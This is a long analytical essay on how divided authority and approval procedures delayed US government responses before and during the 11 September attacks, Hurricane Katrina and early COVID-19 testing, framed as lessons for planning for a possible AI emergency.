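# Bureaucratic delay in fast-moving crises: 11 September, Hurricane Katrina, early COVID-19 testing, and what they imply for an AI emergency

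## What slows a government down in an emergency

Bureaucratic delay is the time a government loses in an emergency because of how it divides work and grants permission to act. *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a 9/11 Commission staff account of the morning of 11 September 2001, describes an example. At 9:49, after United Airlines Flight 93 had been hijacked, staff at the national air traffic command center in Herndon, Virginia, asked the headquarters of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US civil air traffic control, whether to think about "scrambling aircraft", meaning launching military fighters. "God, I don't know," an official at headquarters answered, and added that everybody had just left the room. When Flight 93 crashed fourteen minutes later, nobody at headquarters had asked the military for help.

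During the 11 September attacks, Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the first weeks of COVID-19 in 2020, US agencies had warnings, plans or equipment but still acted late. Investigators later reconstructed all three crises in unusual detail, which makes these cases useful to anyone planning for an AI emergency. An AI emergency here means a sudden, serious threat caused by an AI system through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control.

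### Why the checks exist

Under the procedure in force in 2001, an air traffic controller who suspected a hijacking told a supervisor, and the report went up from there to FAA headquarters. A "hijack coordinator" there then contacted the military command center at the Pentagon, whose officers sought approval from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. An order went out only after they had it, passing down through the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which guards the country's airspace, to the sector that would launch a fighter. The fighter was supposed to follow five miles behind the hijacked plane and watch it.

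The approval procedure was reasonable enough for the hijackings its designers had in mind, in which the pilot reports the problem and the hijackers want to land somewhere. Sending armed aircraft among airliners is dangerous, and a country that keeps its military under civilian control will usually want a civilian to agree first. But the procedure looks absurd when a hijacked aircraft is half an hour from Washington.

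Dividing work among agencies lets each build expertise, and it also stops people from judging their own work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designs tests for new diseases, but it cannot distribute an emergency test kit until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised it, which gives a second set of scientists a chance to catch errors. The separation is also meant to prevent abuse. When Congress set up independent auditors across the government in 1978, a Senate committee argued that officials who control the audits of their own programmes have an inherent conflict of interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026).

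Approvals also protect public money. Before Katrina, governments at every level had failed to sign contracts with suppliers in advance, so they had to buy in a hurry, without time for approvals. The House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* found that this hasty buying caused chaos and created opportunities for waste and fraud.

Written procedures mainly protect against error, above all when staff are tired or new to a task. The evidence suggests that less bureaucracy does not always mean a faster response. In *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) found that the laboratory leading the work had no policies and procedures for developing a test kit. The auditors thought this gap may have contributed to the failure and recommended writing some. The Select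 Committee on Katrina seemed to find the opposite, that inflexible procedures often delayed the response. The two findings are consistent if what matters is whether a procedure was written for the task at hand. The CDC laboratory had no such procedure, and the detailed one the FAA had on 11 September was written for a different kind of hijacking.

### Four delays

It helps to split the time a government takes to respond into four parts.

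- **Recognition delay** is the time between the first sign of trouble and someone understanding what it is.
- **Notification delay** is the time between one body understanding the problem and the body able to act hearing of it.
- **Decision delay** is the time between that body hearing of the problem and an authorised person ordering action.
- **Delivery delay** is the time between the order and the action taking effect.

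Take an invented example. A solvent leaks into a river above a town, and at 06:00 a sensor at the waterworks gives an odd reading. The chemist on duty suspects the sensor, tests a sample by hand, and at 10:00 realises that the water is poisonous. Only the state health department may order people to stop drinking it. The chemist's message passes through a manager and a county office and reaches the department at 13:00. The duty officer there has no power to sign the order and the director is on a flight, so the order comes at 18:00. Delivering warnings to every house and driving in tankers of clean water takes until 06:00 the next morning. The total response time is the sum of the four delays:

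4 hours (recognition) + 3 (notification) + 5 (decision) + 12 (delivery) = 24 hours.

A director who signed at once would save five of those hours and a perfect sensor would save four, but neither would shorten the drive. The steps can also overlap. If the department starts sending tankers at 13:00, when it first hears of the leak, they arrive at 01:00 and the total falls to nineteen hours, even though no step is faster. In doing so, the department risks sending the tankers unnecessarily.

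Whether 24 hours is too slow depends on how quickly the danger arrives. The town has time to respond if the solvent takes two days to reach the taps, but if it takes six hours, people will be drinking it before the health department hears of the problem.

Real cases are harder to classify. By these definitions, the 9:49 exchange was part of a notification delay, though it sounds like a decision delay. FAA headquarters knew of the hijacking by 9:34, but the military, which had the fighters, first heard of it at 10:07, after the crash. Recognition delay is the hardest of the four to measure, since people often identify the "first sign" only once they know the outcome.

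### Two ways to be wrong

Any rule about who must approve an action can let officials act when they shouldn't or stop them from acting when they should. Requiring another approval makes mistaken actions rarer, because one more person may spot the problem, but it also makes failures to act more common, because that person may be unavailable.

On 11 September, officials both reacted to false alarms and failed to seek military help with a real hijacking. At 9:21 an FAA center told the military that American Airlines Flight 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington, 35 minutes after it had hit the World Trade Center. Commanders launched fighters from Virginia in response. Later they sent others from Ohio and Michigan to intercept Delta Flight 1989, which had not been hijacked. FAA headquarters never asked the military for help with United 93, which had been.

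The Delta mistake did little harm. Fighters went to intercept the airliner, but the military soon learned that its crew was still in control, and the plane landed in Cleveland. If the fighter pilots had had standing permission to fire on any aircraft reported as hijacked, the false alarm could have led them to kill everyone on board. So the case for requiring an extra approval is much stronger for irreversible actions than for ones officials can call off.

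In ordinary times, people notice wrongful action more than delay. A crooked contract or a faulty medical test causes a scandal, but help that arrives a week later than it could have rarely does. Rules shaped by this experience tend to favor caution, and the people who work under them probably do too. The Select Committee wrote of a "risk-averse culture that pervades big government". An emergency makes waiting more harmful, often within hours, but the rules stay the same.

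Besides loosening approvals, governments can improve the information officials receive. The report about American 11 was mistaken, and better-informed officials would have made fewer errors of both haste and delay.

### The three crises

On 11 September 2001, nineteen al Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York, at 8:46 and 9:03, and one into the Pentagon at 9:37. The fourth, United 93, crashed in a Pennsylvania field at 10:03 after its passengers fought back. The 9/11 Commission counted more than 2,600 dead at the World Trade Center, 125 at the Pentagon and 256 on the planes. A later tally by site, reported by the broadcaster KQ2, gives 2,753 victims in New York, 184 at the Pentagon and 40 in Pennsylvania, or 2,977 in all. The CIA and the FBI had information about parts of the plot before the attacks. That morning, the FAA and NORAD, chiefly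 NORAD's Northeast Air Defense Sector (NEADS), were responsible for the defence.

Hurricane Katrina came ashore in Louisiana on 29 August 2005. Its surge overtopped and broke the levees, and within about a day water covered roughly 80% of New Orleans. *Hurricane Katrina* (May 2006), a report by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, put the dead at more than 1,500. The National Hurricane Center first published a figure above 1,800, then revised it to 1,392 after researchers worked through medical logs for more than a thousand victims. The revised total, which rests on better evidence than either earlier number, consists of 520 direct deaths, 565 indirect deaths (more than half from heart and circulatory causes) and 307 that the researchers could not classify. City and state governments had the first duty to respond. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA),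 its parent the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and the military were there to support them.

The first US case of COVID-19 was confirmed on 20 January 2020. The CDC had begun work on a test days earlier, and in February it sent kits to state and local public health laboratories. Within days, some laboratories reported that the kits were not working properly, and a working version followed only in late February. The FDA, which like the CDC is part of HHS, decided which other tests laboratories could use. The pandemic killed more than a million people in the United States, and it is unknown how many of them earlier testing would have saved.

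### Who investigated, and what they could demand

Most of what the public knows about these delays comes from official inquiries. The investigators had legal powers that journalists and scholars lack, but they also answered to politicians.

The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003* created the 9/11 Commission and gave it eighteen months. The president chose the chairman, the senior Democrat in the Senate chose the vice chairman, and party leaders in Congress chose the other eight members. No more than five of the ten could come from either party. The commission could subpoena witnesses and documents, and a federal court could punish refusal as contempt. But a subpoena needed either the agreement of the chairman and vice chairman or six votes, so neither party could issue one alone.

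The commissioners used their subpoena power selectively. In November 2003 they voted to subpoena NORAD's records but not yet those of the White House or the CIA, according to Government Executive's *Sept. 11 commission to subpoena Pentagon for critical documents* (2003). The commission's two leaders, Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, preferred negotiating with the White House to a court fight they might lose, the journalist Judith Miller wrote in *The Hurdles of Inquiry*. Elizabeth Drew wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2004 that the CIA's director refused to let them question captured al Qaeda members, including the plot's organiser, and that the commissioners could only submit questions and read reports of the answers.

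Kean thought the commission had been "set up to fail", with members chosen by partisan leaders and a deadline in an election season, its senior adviser Ernest May recalled in *When Government Writes History*, in The New Republic. Max Holland's *An Old Schism Haunts the 9/11 Commission* describes how Democrats blamed the Bush administration and Republicans blamed Clinton's in the hearings of April 2004. The final report was nevertheless unanimous, partly because the commissioners assigned no individual blame and gave no explicit opinion on whether anyone could have prevented the attacks. The reporter Philip Shenon later alleged in a book that the executive director had softened criticism of the White House. Former commissioners and staff immediately disputed this, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Inside the 9/11 Commission* (2008) noted.

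These compromises weaken the commission's findings about presidents far more than its minute-by-minute account of the attacks. Its staff had tapes, radar data and computer logs from that morning, and used them to show that the military's account was wrong. NORAD officials had testified that they learned of United 93's hijacking at 9:16, but the flight was still proceeding normally at that time.

Congressional committees can issue subpoenas too, if their leaders are willing. The Senate committee on Katrina interviewed more than 325 witnesses and reviewed over 838,000 pages. The White House gave it about 17,000 pages, most of them already public or written by other agencies, and provided none of the witnesses the committee had asked to interview. In March 2006 Senator Joseph Lieberman, the senior Democrat, asked the Republican chairman, Susan Collins, to issue subpoenas, and she declined. This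 account comes from *Additional Views*, by Lieberman, Levin and four other Democrats, who had a political interest in criticizing a Republican president. But Collins had agreed with them about the withholding, and in January had co-signed a letter demanding that the White House stop telling agencies to keep back material about its role.

Louisiana's governor, by contrast, handed over more than 8,000 pages and made available all six aides the committee wanted to interview. The record of Katrina is therefore fuller on failures in Baton Rouge, the state capital, than on any in the White House, and a reader who counts documented mistakes will misjudge the balance between the two. Congress was also judging a system it had funded and overseen, though the House Select Committee did use a single clause to accept some blame on Congress's behalf.

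Congress began placing independent auditors, called inspectors general, across the government in 1978, and there are now 70. They can see their agency's records, subpoena documents and report directly to Congress. To study the failed test kit, HHS's auditors interviewed the staff involved and read draft procedures, emails from January to March 2020 and the CDC's analysis of the fault. They could recommend changes but not order them, and the CDC's formal reply neither agreed nor disagreed.

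The weakness of this arrangement is that the president appoints the inspectors general of the large departments and can remove them. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* quotes the Supreme Court's description of removal as "a powerful tool for control". By late May 2020, during the pandemic, President Trump had removed or replaced the inspectors general for the intelligence agencies and the State Department, and the acting ones at Defense and Transportation, according to the Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* (2020). Congress tightened the rules on removal in 2022. HHS's auditors published their report in October 2023, when the test kits had been out of the news for more than three years and a different president was in office and had little reason to protect the decisions of early 2020.

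## Before 11 September 2001: how the CIA and FBI lost track of two hijackers

Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi were two of the five men who hijacked the airliner that hit the Pentagon. The CIA had identified Mihdhar by early January 2000, twenty months before the attacks, and knew that he held a US visa. Both men later lived in California under their own names. The FBI, whose job was to find terrorists inside the United States, did not learn until 22 August 2001 that the two men had entered the country.

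The fullest account of the case is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006). Its investigators finished in 2004, but a criminal trial delayed the complete public version. The report uses false first names for most of the officers, such as Dwight, John, Mary and Donna.

### The message that never went

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, learned that several people linked to al Qaeda planned to meet in Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia. The NSA had the first names of three of them, Nawaf, Khalid and Salem. US agencies were already on alert for attacks around the millennium. The CIA soon identified Khalid as Khalid al-Mihdhar, who reached Kuala Lumpur on 5 January 2000. CIA headquarters received a photocopy of his Saudi passport, which contained a multiple-entry US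 visa. He had given New York as his destination on the visa application.

One unit in the CIA's Counterterrorist Center worked only on Osama bin Laden, and several FBI employees were on loan to it. One of them, Dwight, read the cables (internal CIA messages) about the visa within hours. At about 9:30 a.m. he began drafting a formal message to tell FBI headquarters and the FBI's New York office. At about 4 p.m. a CIA desk officer added a note asking him to hold off for now, on the instructions of John, the unit's deputy chief. FBI staff on loan could not pass on CIA information, even by telephone, without a CIA supervisor's approval. Eight days later Dwight e-mailed John to ask, "Is this a no go or should I remake it in some way", but investigators found no reply.

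The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) dates the draft to 5 January and says it was not sent "apparently" because it was in the wrong format or needed editing. The Justice Department's investigators could not establish a reason. Everyone they asked, including Dwight, said they remembered nothing about the message.

About three hours after adding her note, the same desk officer sent CIA stations another cable saying that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone to the FBI. Neither inspector general could confirm this, and the Justice Department's investigators found no trace of the documents in FBI files. The cable probably made matters worse, because a CIA officer who later looked up the case would have concluded that the FBI already knew.

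On the night of 5 January and the next morning, a CIA officer briefed two FBI supervisors on Mihdhar's movements in Malaysia but did not mention the visa, the one fact that made Mihdhar the FBI's concern. He then e-mailed colleagues a record of exactly what he had told the supervisors, in case the FBI complained later.

### From Bangkok to New York

On 8 January Mihdhar, Hazmi and a third man flew to Bangkok, where the CIA lost them. In early March CIA officers in Bangkok reported that Hazmi had flown on to Los Angeles on 15 January. Another CIA office replied that it had read the report "with interest", but nobody told the FBI or asked the State Department to put Hazmi on its watchlist of suspected terrorists. Mihdhar had been on the same flight, but the Justice Department's investigators found that nobody in US intelligence realised this until August 2001.

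The way the CIA assigned work is part of the explanation. According to *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, desk officers in the bin Laden unit, unlike FBI agents, were not responsible for a case from start to finish. After the trail went cold in January, the officer who had been following the group moved on to other things. By March, nobody was assigned to read the new cable and act on it.

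The two men settled in San Diego, and in May they moved into the home of an FBI informant. The FBI learned this only after the attacks. Mihdhar left the country in June 2000.

In October al Qaeda bombed an American destroyer, the USS *Cole*, in Yemen. FBI agents suspected a man known as Khallad of directing the attack. In January 2001 the CIA showed two photographs from Kuala Lumpur to an informant it shared with the FBI, and he was 90 percent certain that one of them showed Khallad. This connected Mihdhar to a crime that the FBI was already investigating, but the FBI did not find out. The FBI's officer attended most of the interview but did not speak the informant's languages, and his CIA colleague usually did not translate. The CIA recorded the identification in an internal cable that the FBI could not see. FBI agents had wrongly assumed that the reports the CIA sent to other agencies contained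 everything important.

On 11 June 2001 Donna, an analyst at FBI headquarters, brought photographs of the Kuala Lumpur group to agents in New York investigating the *Cole* bombing. A CIA analyst came with her. The agents wanted to know who had taken the pictures and why. Donna had found NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East, but believed she could not share them with criminal investigators. The CIA analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and the identification of Khallad, but kept quiet. He later told investigators he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. Mihdhar received a new US visa on 13 June and landed in New York on 4 July.

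### The wall

The restriction that worried Donna was part of "the wall", a set of rules separating intelligence investigations from criminal ones. The wall grew out of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. Under FISA, a special court can approve a search or a wiretap if there is probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Unlike for a criminal warrant, the government does not have to connect the target to a crime, but the 1978 act required it to certify that "the purpose" of the surveillance was to gather foreign intelligence.

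This created a risk that prosecutors would use FISA to get around the protections that apply in criminal cases. In 1980, in a case that had begun before FISA, a federal appeals court ruled that the government could forgo a criminal warrant only if it was acting "primarily" for foreign intelligence. The court thought this was doubtful once prosecutors had taken a central role. Other courts applied the same test to FISA, so the Justice Department had to worry that a trial judge might throw out evidence or that the FISA court might refuse a warrant.

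Until the mid-1990s the Justice Department had an unwritten policy that its criminal lawyers could advise on intelligence cases but not control them. In 1994 the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and the department's chief intelligence lawyer feared that agents and prosecutors had worked too closely on the case. In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno signed written procedures for intelligence cases.

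The 1995 procedures were less strict than many people later assumed. They required the FBI to tell the Justice Department's Criminal Division whenever facts reasonably indicated a significant federal crime. Prosecutors could advise on how to keep a criminal case possible, but they could not direct the surveillance. The FBI needed approval from Washington to take a case to a local federal prosecutor.

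In practice the FBI almost stopped talking to prosecutors. The Justice Department office that took FISA applications to court discouraged contact, and the FBI's deputy director told agents that going around that office was a "career stopper". By 2000 a departmental review team was describing the Criminal Division as "radioactive" to the FBI. Between 1995 and 1997 the FBI had also begun to separate its own intelligence agents from its criminal agents, so the wall now separated agents within the same office.

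Then the government discovered errors in about 100 FISA applications, many of them about how well it was keeping intelligence and criminal investigations apart. From October 2000 the FISA court made everyone who reviewed FISA material sign a statement that passing it to criminal investigators needed the court's approval. FBI staff called the statement "a contempt letter". After finding more errors in 2001, the court refused to accept any application supported by one particular FBI supervisor. The NSA put a restriction on all the counterterrorism intelligence it sent to the FBI, because checking each report for FISA material would have slowed its reporting.

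FBI employees told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that they came to fear losing their jobs if they shared too much information, but they faced no similar penalty for sharing too little. In 2002 the appeals court for FISA cases ruled that neither the statute nor the Constitution had ever required the wall.

The wall does not explain why the FBI heard nothing about the visa in 2000, because it governed how information was handled inside the Justice Department, and Dwight's message had not left the CIA. The wall affected this case later, at the June meeting and in the search that followed.

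### The search

In the summer of 2001 John, by then on loan to the FBI, asked for a new review of the Kuala Lumpur material. Mary, an FBI analyst at the CIA's bin Laden unit, was assigned to do it in her free time. She began on 24 July and found a cable about Mihdhar's visa the same day. On 21 August she found the report of Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. "It all clicks for me", she later told investigators of that moment. The next day she and Donna learned from immigration records that Mihdhar had entered the country in July and apparently had not left. They found no record of Hazmi leaving, but wrongly assumed that he had gone in June 2000.

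The State Department put both men on its watchlist on 24 August, too late to keep them out. Donna had telephoned the FBI's New York office on 23 August to say that a request was coming. She sent it in writing on 28 August and marked it "Routine", the lowest of three levels of urgency, which gave the office 30 days to respond. She later explained that the case was "no bigger" than any other intelligence case. She saw Mihdhar as a possible link to the *Cole* bombing and did not suspect him of preparing an attack in the United States.

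One of the *Cole* investigators saw the request and wanted to join the search. He argued that a criminal investigation could use more agents and get records faster. Donna told him that the wall ruled this out and asked him to delete his copy of the request. She also consulted an FBI lawyer, who by her account agreed with her. On 29 August the agent wrote back that "someday someone will die" and that the public would not understand.

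The 9/11 Commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules. The agent could have looked for Mihdhar under the existing *Cole* investigation, without opening a new case. The NSA had also agreed to let criminal investigators see its information. By its own account, it gave permission no later than 28 August, but on the 29th Donna was still telling colleagues that the material was not cleared.

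So the search went to a single agent who had graduated from the FBI academy the year before and had never run an intelligence investigation. He was busy with another case over the weekend and started on 4 September. He asked immigration officials to look out for Mihdhar, but described him as a potential witness and did not tick the box for security or terrorism. He checked New York hotels, local police records and a commercial database, but found neither man. The FBI found Hazmi in the commercial database after the attacks. On 10 September the agent drafted a request asking the Los Angeles office for help, and it was sent the next day.

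The FBI's delays were short compared with the CIA's. The FBI took seven days to open an investigation after learning about the two men, and another six to start looking for them. But it had learned about the visa 595 days after Dwight's draft. Most of that was notification delay, since Dwight had understood on the first morning that the FBI needed to know. Some was recognition delay, because many of his colleagues seem to have read the same information without seeing why it mattered.

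### Fifty or sixty readers

Between January and March 2000, some 50 to 60 people read at least one of six CIA cables about the two men's travel, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General. They included managers, analysts, junior staff, officers overseas, and people on loan from the FBI and NSA. The Counterterrorist Center had reminded all CIA field offices in December 1999 of their duty to nominate suspected terrorists for the watchlist, but nobody nominated these two. The inspector general blamed excessive workload, unclear responsibilities and poor management, and found that the CIA had no "coherent, functioning watchlisting program".

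The number may overstate how many people had a real chance to act. FBI staff at the bin Laden unit told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that they often skimmed cables to see whether they had to do anything, and several did not remember cables that computer records showed they had opened. This hardly excuses the system, because sending a cable to more readers doesn't help if none of them is responsible for acting on it.

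The FBI employees on loan to the CIA might have filled the gap, but neither agency had defined their role. Some CIA officers thought they were there to pick out whatever the FBI needed, and one said that the CIA was not going to "spoon feed" the bureau. The FBI staff said that this was not their job and that the CIA would have distrusted them if it had been. In New York, FBI agents believed that a CIA officer in their building was alerting them to useful reports, but he thought it was enough to print the reports and leave them in a secure room.

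The CIA regularly shared information with the FBI, so a refusal to share does not by itself explain the failure. From July 1999 to 10 September 2001, the bin Laden unit sent more than 1,000 formal messages of the kind Dwight drafted, most of them to the FBI. With so many messages, a single missing one was easy to overlook, and the agencies had no routine check that would have caught it.

The CIA's inspector general thought managers were still accountable for a shared failure and recommended that a board review the performance of several of them. Officials objected in the CIA's *Joint Response to OIG Report*, alleging "serious problems" with the facts and a selective use of cables. The CIA's director, Porter Goss, rejected the proposed board in October 2005, and his successor stood by that decision when the agency released the report's summary in 2007. In a statement carried by Small Wars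 Journal, the successor noted that the inspector general had found no misconduct and said that the officers had worked "flat out" with inadequate resources. The two sides could both be right, since overwork explains why a tired officer missed a cable but not why managers had left the watchlisting duty so unclear.

### Two other warnings

In July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote to headquarters about the number of people "of investigative interest" attending aviation schools in the state. He suspected that bin Laden might be sending students to them. Williams recommended that the FBI list such schools, contact them, discuss his theory with other intelligence agencies and seek visa information on applicants. The FBI did none of these things. The managers he addressed did not see the memo until after the attacks, and the New York office, which also received it,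 took no action.

The memo got lost inside the FBI, with no second agency or wall involved. The Justice Department's investigators found that the bureau had an ineffective system for assigning work and too few analysts looking for broader patterns. Like the March 2000 cable, the memo reached an organisation in which nobody was clearly required to respond.

People did respond in the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen. He knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747, and the FBI's Minneapolis office opened an investigation on 15 August 2001. Immigration officers soon arrested him for overstaying his visa. The FBI agents suspected a hijacking plot and wanted to search his laptop.

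The Minneapolis agents had two possible routes to a warrant. A criminal warrant required probable cause of a crime, which headquarters doubted they had. Headquarters also believed that approaching a prosecutor first would spoil any later request under FISA, so the wall did play a part. A FISA warrant required evidence that Moussaoui was an agent of a foreign power. French officials connected him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI lawyers didn't think that was enough. When a headquarters agent complained that the Minneapolis office was getting people "spun up", a supervisor in that office replied that he was trying to stop someone flying a plane into the World Trade Center.

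Headquarters may have been right about the law, since the Justice Department's investigators found that probable cause "was not clear", but they criticised the FBI for not reconsidering a criminal warrant after the FISA attempt failed. Agents in Minneapolis had recognised the danger quickly, and word of the case spread widely. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, received a briefing on 23 August titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He considered it an FBI matter and did not raise it with the White House or the FBI.

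British officials received a request for help about Moussaoui on 21 August but did not treat it as a priority. On 13 September they passed on the decisive intelligence, that he had attended an al Qaeda training camp in Afghanistan. Ahmed Ressam, a terrorist already in US custody, could also have identified Moussaoui from the camps.

### Organisation or noise?

In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that these failures had organisational causes. In her account, the CIA and FBI did not adapt after the Cold War because organisations resist change, politicians gain little from reforming intelligence agencies, and the American system of government makes reform easy to block. She traced 340 recommendations for reform made in the decade before the attacks and found that only 35 had been fully implemented. If she is right, better officers in the same jobs would have made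 many of the same mistakes.

The 9/11 Commission also blamed the way the agencies were organised. The CIA focused on places and the FBI on people, and nobody was looking for foreigners coming to attack targets inside the United States. In the summer of 2001, John was worried about an attack in Southeast Asia and did not ask whether any of the Kuala Lumpur group might be in the United States.

Sceptics draw on Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), which distinguishes signals, the clues to what an enemy is about to do, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. She argued that American officials had plenty of signals before the Japanese attack in 1941 but could tell them from the noise only afterwards. The judge Richard Posner similarly argued in his 2004 review of the commission's report that surprise attacks are inherently hard to prevent,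 and he doubted that reorganising the agencies would help much.

Officials had a great many threat reports to sort through in 2001. The president's daily intelligence briefing carried more than 40 articles about bin Laden between 20 January and 10 September. On 24 May alone, officials dealt with reports of plots in Yemen and Italy and of a terrorist cell in Canada. Most threats seemed to concern targets overseas. The FBI also had about 70 open investigations that it connected to bin Laden.

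The organisational explanation seems much stronger for Mihdhar and Hazmi, because officers did not need to foresee the plot to act correctly. The CIA had already singled the two men out, followed Mihdhar across Asia and photographed him. Its own rules called for watchlisting suspected terrorists, whatever they were planning. Dwight needed only a few hours to see that the FBI should hear about the visa. By contrast, it would have taken extraordinary foresight to see from the Phoenix memo that al Qaeda would crash airliners into buildings. Williams himself was thinking more of bombs on planes.

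Whether a piece of information looks like noise also depends on what people are looking for. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight — and Hindsight*, the Counterterrorist Center never drew up a list of signs that terrorists were preparing to use aircraft as weapons, such as suspects training to fly large jets. With such a list, an analyst might have connected the Phoenix memo with Moussaoui's arrest even without guessing the plot.

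### Would it have stopped the attacks?

Many FBI witnesses told the 9/11 Commission that even if agents had found Mihdhar, they could only have followed him onto the plane. The commissioners disagreed, because they thought the FBI could have held both men for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case, and that their detention alone might have derailed the plot. But they also thought investigators would have needed luck as well as skill to find the pair in time, even if a search had begun on 23 August.

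The agencies would have had a better chance if they had acted earlier. If the CIA had watchlisted Mihdhar in January 2000, officials might have stopped him at the border that month, or refused him a visa or entry in the summer of 2001. If the CIA had instead told the FBI about him, agents could have watched the two men for months. The CIA Office of Inspector General thought that surveillance might have revealed flight training, sources of money and links to other plotters. But it found no "silver bullet" that would have let the agencies predict or prevent the attacks.

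Removing the two men might not have stopped the plot. In August 2001 an immigration inspector in Florida turned away another intended hijacker, and the plot went ahead with four men on United 93 instead of five. With a year's notice, Al Qaeda could presumably have replaced Mihdhar and Hazmi too. Watching them had more potential because it could have led the FBI to the other hijackers, but only if the FBI recognised what it was seeing. Acting on the visa in 2000 would have given the government a real chance of disrupting the plot, though nobody can say how large a chance.

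### What changed afterwards

The first reform removed the wall between intelligence and criminal investigators. In October 2001 Congress changed the FISA test from "the purpose" to "a significant purpose" and expressly allowed the two groups to work together. The Justice Department issued new procedures in March 2002, and the appeals court upheld the department's position later that year.

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004 dealt with the divisions between agencies. Until then, the director of the CIA had also overseen the other intelligence agencies. The act gave that responsibility to a new director of national intelligence. It also gave a legal basis to the National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts from different agencies could work with each other's information, and required the president to set up a system for sharing information about terrorism.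 But most of the intelligence budget stayed in the Defense Department, and the act protected the legal powers of department heads, so the new director often had to persuade agencies he could not command.

An early test came on 25 December 2009, when Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit. His father had warned the US embassy in Nigeria the month before. The warning reached the National Counterterrorism Center, and other agencies held further clues, but nobody put Abdulmutallab on the no-fly list. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2010 that no agency had seen itself as responsible for tracking every terrorist threat. Agencies had shared information much better than in 2000, but it was still unclear who was responsible for acting on it.

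In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, added the sharing of terrorism information to its list of high-risk government problems. It removed the issue in 2017, after judging that agencies had made enough progress.

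## The morning of 11 September: air traffic control and air defence

When Mihdhar, Hazmi and seventeen other hijackers boarded four airliners on 11 September 2001, the job of stopping them passed to air traffic controllers and fighter pilots. The first hijacking began at 8:14 or just after, and the last plane crashed at 10:03, about 109 minutes later. The 9/11 Commission found that the military learned of the first hijacking nine minutes before that plane crashed and had no advance notice of the other three.

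### The hijack protocol

Under the protocol, a request for fighters had to go up through FAA headquarters and the Pentagon to the Secretary of Defense's office before an order could come down. The order would then pass through NORAD's main headquarters in Colorado and a regional one in Florida before it reached NEADS, in upstate New York.

*The First 109 Minutes* (Jones, 2011), an Air Force history of the attacks, notes that the military and the FAA had both reissued their rules for escorting hijacked planes that summer. Fighters were to follow the hijacked plane and, in an emergency, help with search and rescue. One base commander recalled a joke among military personnel that the real purpose of an escort was "plotting the wreckage". The rules did not mention shooting the plane down.

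The two agencies had last handled a hijacking together in February 1993, when a man with a starter's pistol forced a Lufthansa plane to fly to New York. The White House at first opposed using fighters, then agreed, and the military took more than six hours to get a fighter behind the plane. That was fast enough because the hijacking lasted eleven and a half hours and the airline's pilot flew the plane throughout.

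The protocol rested on three assumptions, all of which failed on 11 September. One was that a hijacked plane would be easy to identify. Controllers relied on the transponder, a device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity and altitude, and they expected a captive pilot to signal the hijacking by setting it to code 7500. The hijackers killed or disabled the pilots, switched off the transponders on three planes and changed the code on the fourth. Controllers could still look for plain radar echoes, but an echo does not identify the plane or give its altitude.

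The designers also expected to have time for a request to go up one chain of command and an order to come down another. American 11 hit the World Trade Center 22 minutes after a controller realised that hijackers had taken the plane.

Finally, they expected hijackers to land and negotiate. The FAA's security office mentioned suicide hijackings in a briefing to airlines and airports in the spring of 2001, but added that "we have no indication that any group is currently thinking in that direction".

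At the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), a commissioner read out a staff note saying that most managers at FAA headquarters remembered little or nothing about their roles in a hijacking. Investigators had struggled to find two witnesses who named the same person as hijack coordinator. Two former FAA officials replied that the agency's security staff and field managers had known what to do. The two officials seem to have been largely right, at least about the field managers.

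The military had few fighters ready to send in any case. NORAD had fourteen on alert nationwide, and NEADS could call on four of them: two at Otis base on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, and two at Langley, Virginia.

### American 11

At 8:14 the pilots of American 11 stopped answering Boston Center, one of the FAA's 22 regional control centers. The plane's transponder stopped transmitting at 8:21. The controller told his supervisor that something was seriously wrong, but neither suspected a hijacking, and they followed the routine for a plane with a broken radio. At 8:24:38 a hijacker's voice came over the frequency. The controller could not make out the opening words, "We have some planes", but seconds later he heard the man order everyone to keep still and realized the plane had been hijacked. A flight attendant had told American Airlines about the hijacking at 8:19.

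Boston Center's managers began reporting the hijacking to their superiors at 8:25. By 8:32 FAA headquarters knew of it, and staff there started to follow the protocol but did not contact the Pentagon. At 8:34 Boston Center itself tried to reach the military through an FAA facility on Cape Cod. It also tried a fighter base in Atlantic City, unaware that the base no longer kept fighters on alert. It reached NEADS at 8:37:52. The person who answered asked whether this was "real-world or exercise", because NORAD was running an exercise that day. General Ralph Eberhart, NORAD's commander, later estimated that the confusion caused a delay of 30 seconds at most. He thought the exercise had helped overall, because more people were at their posts.

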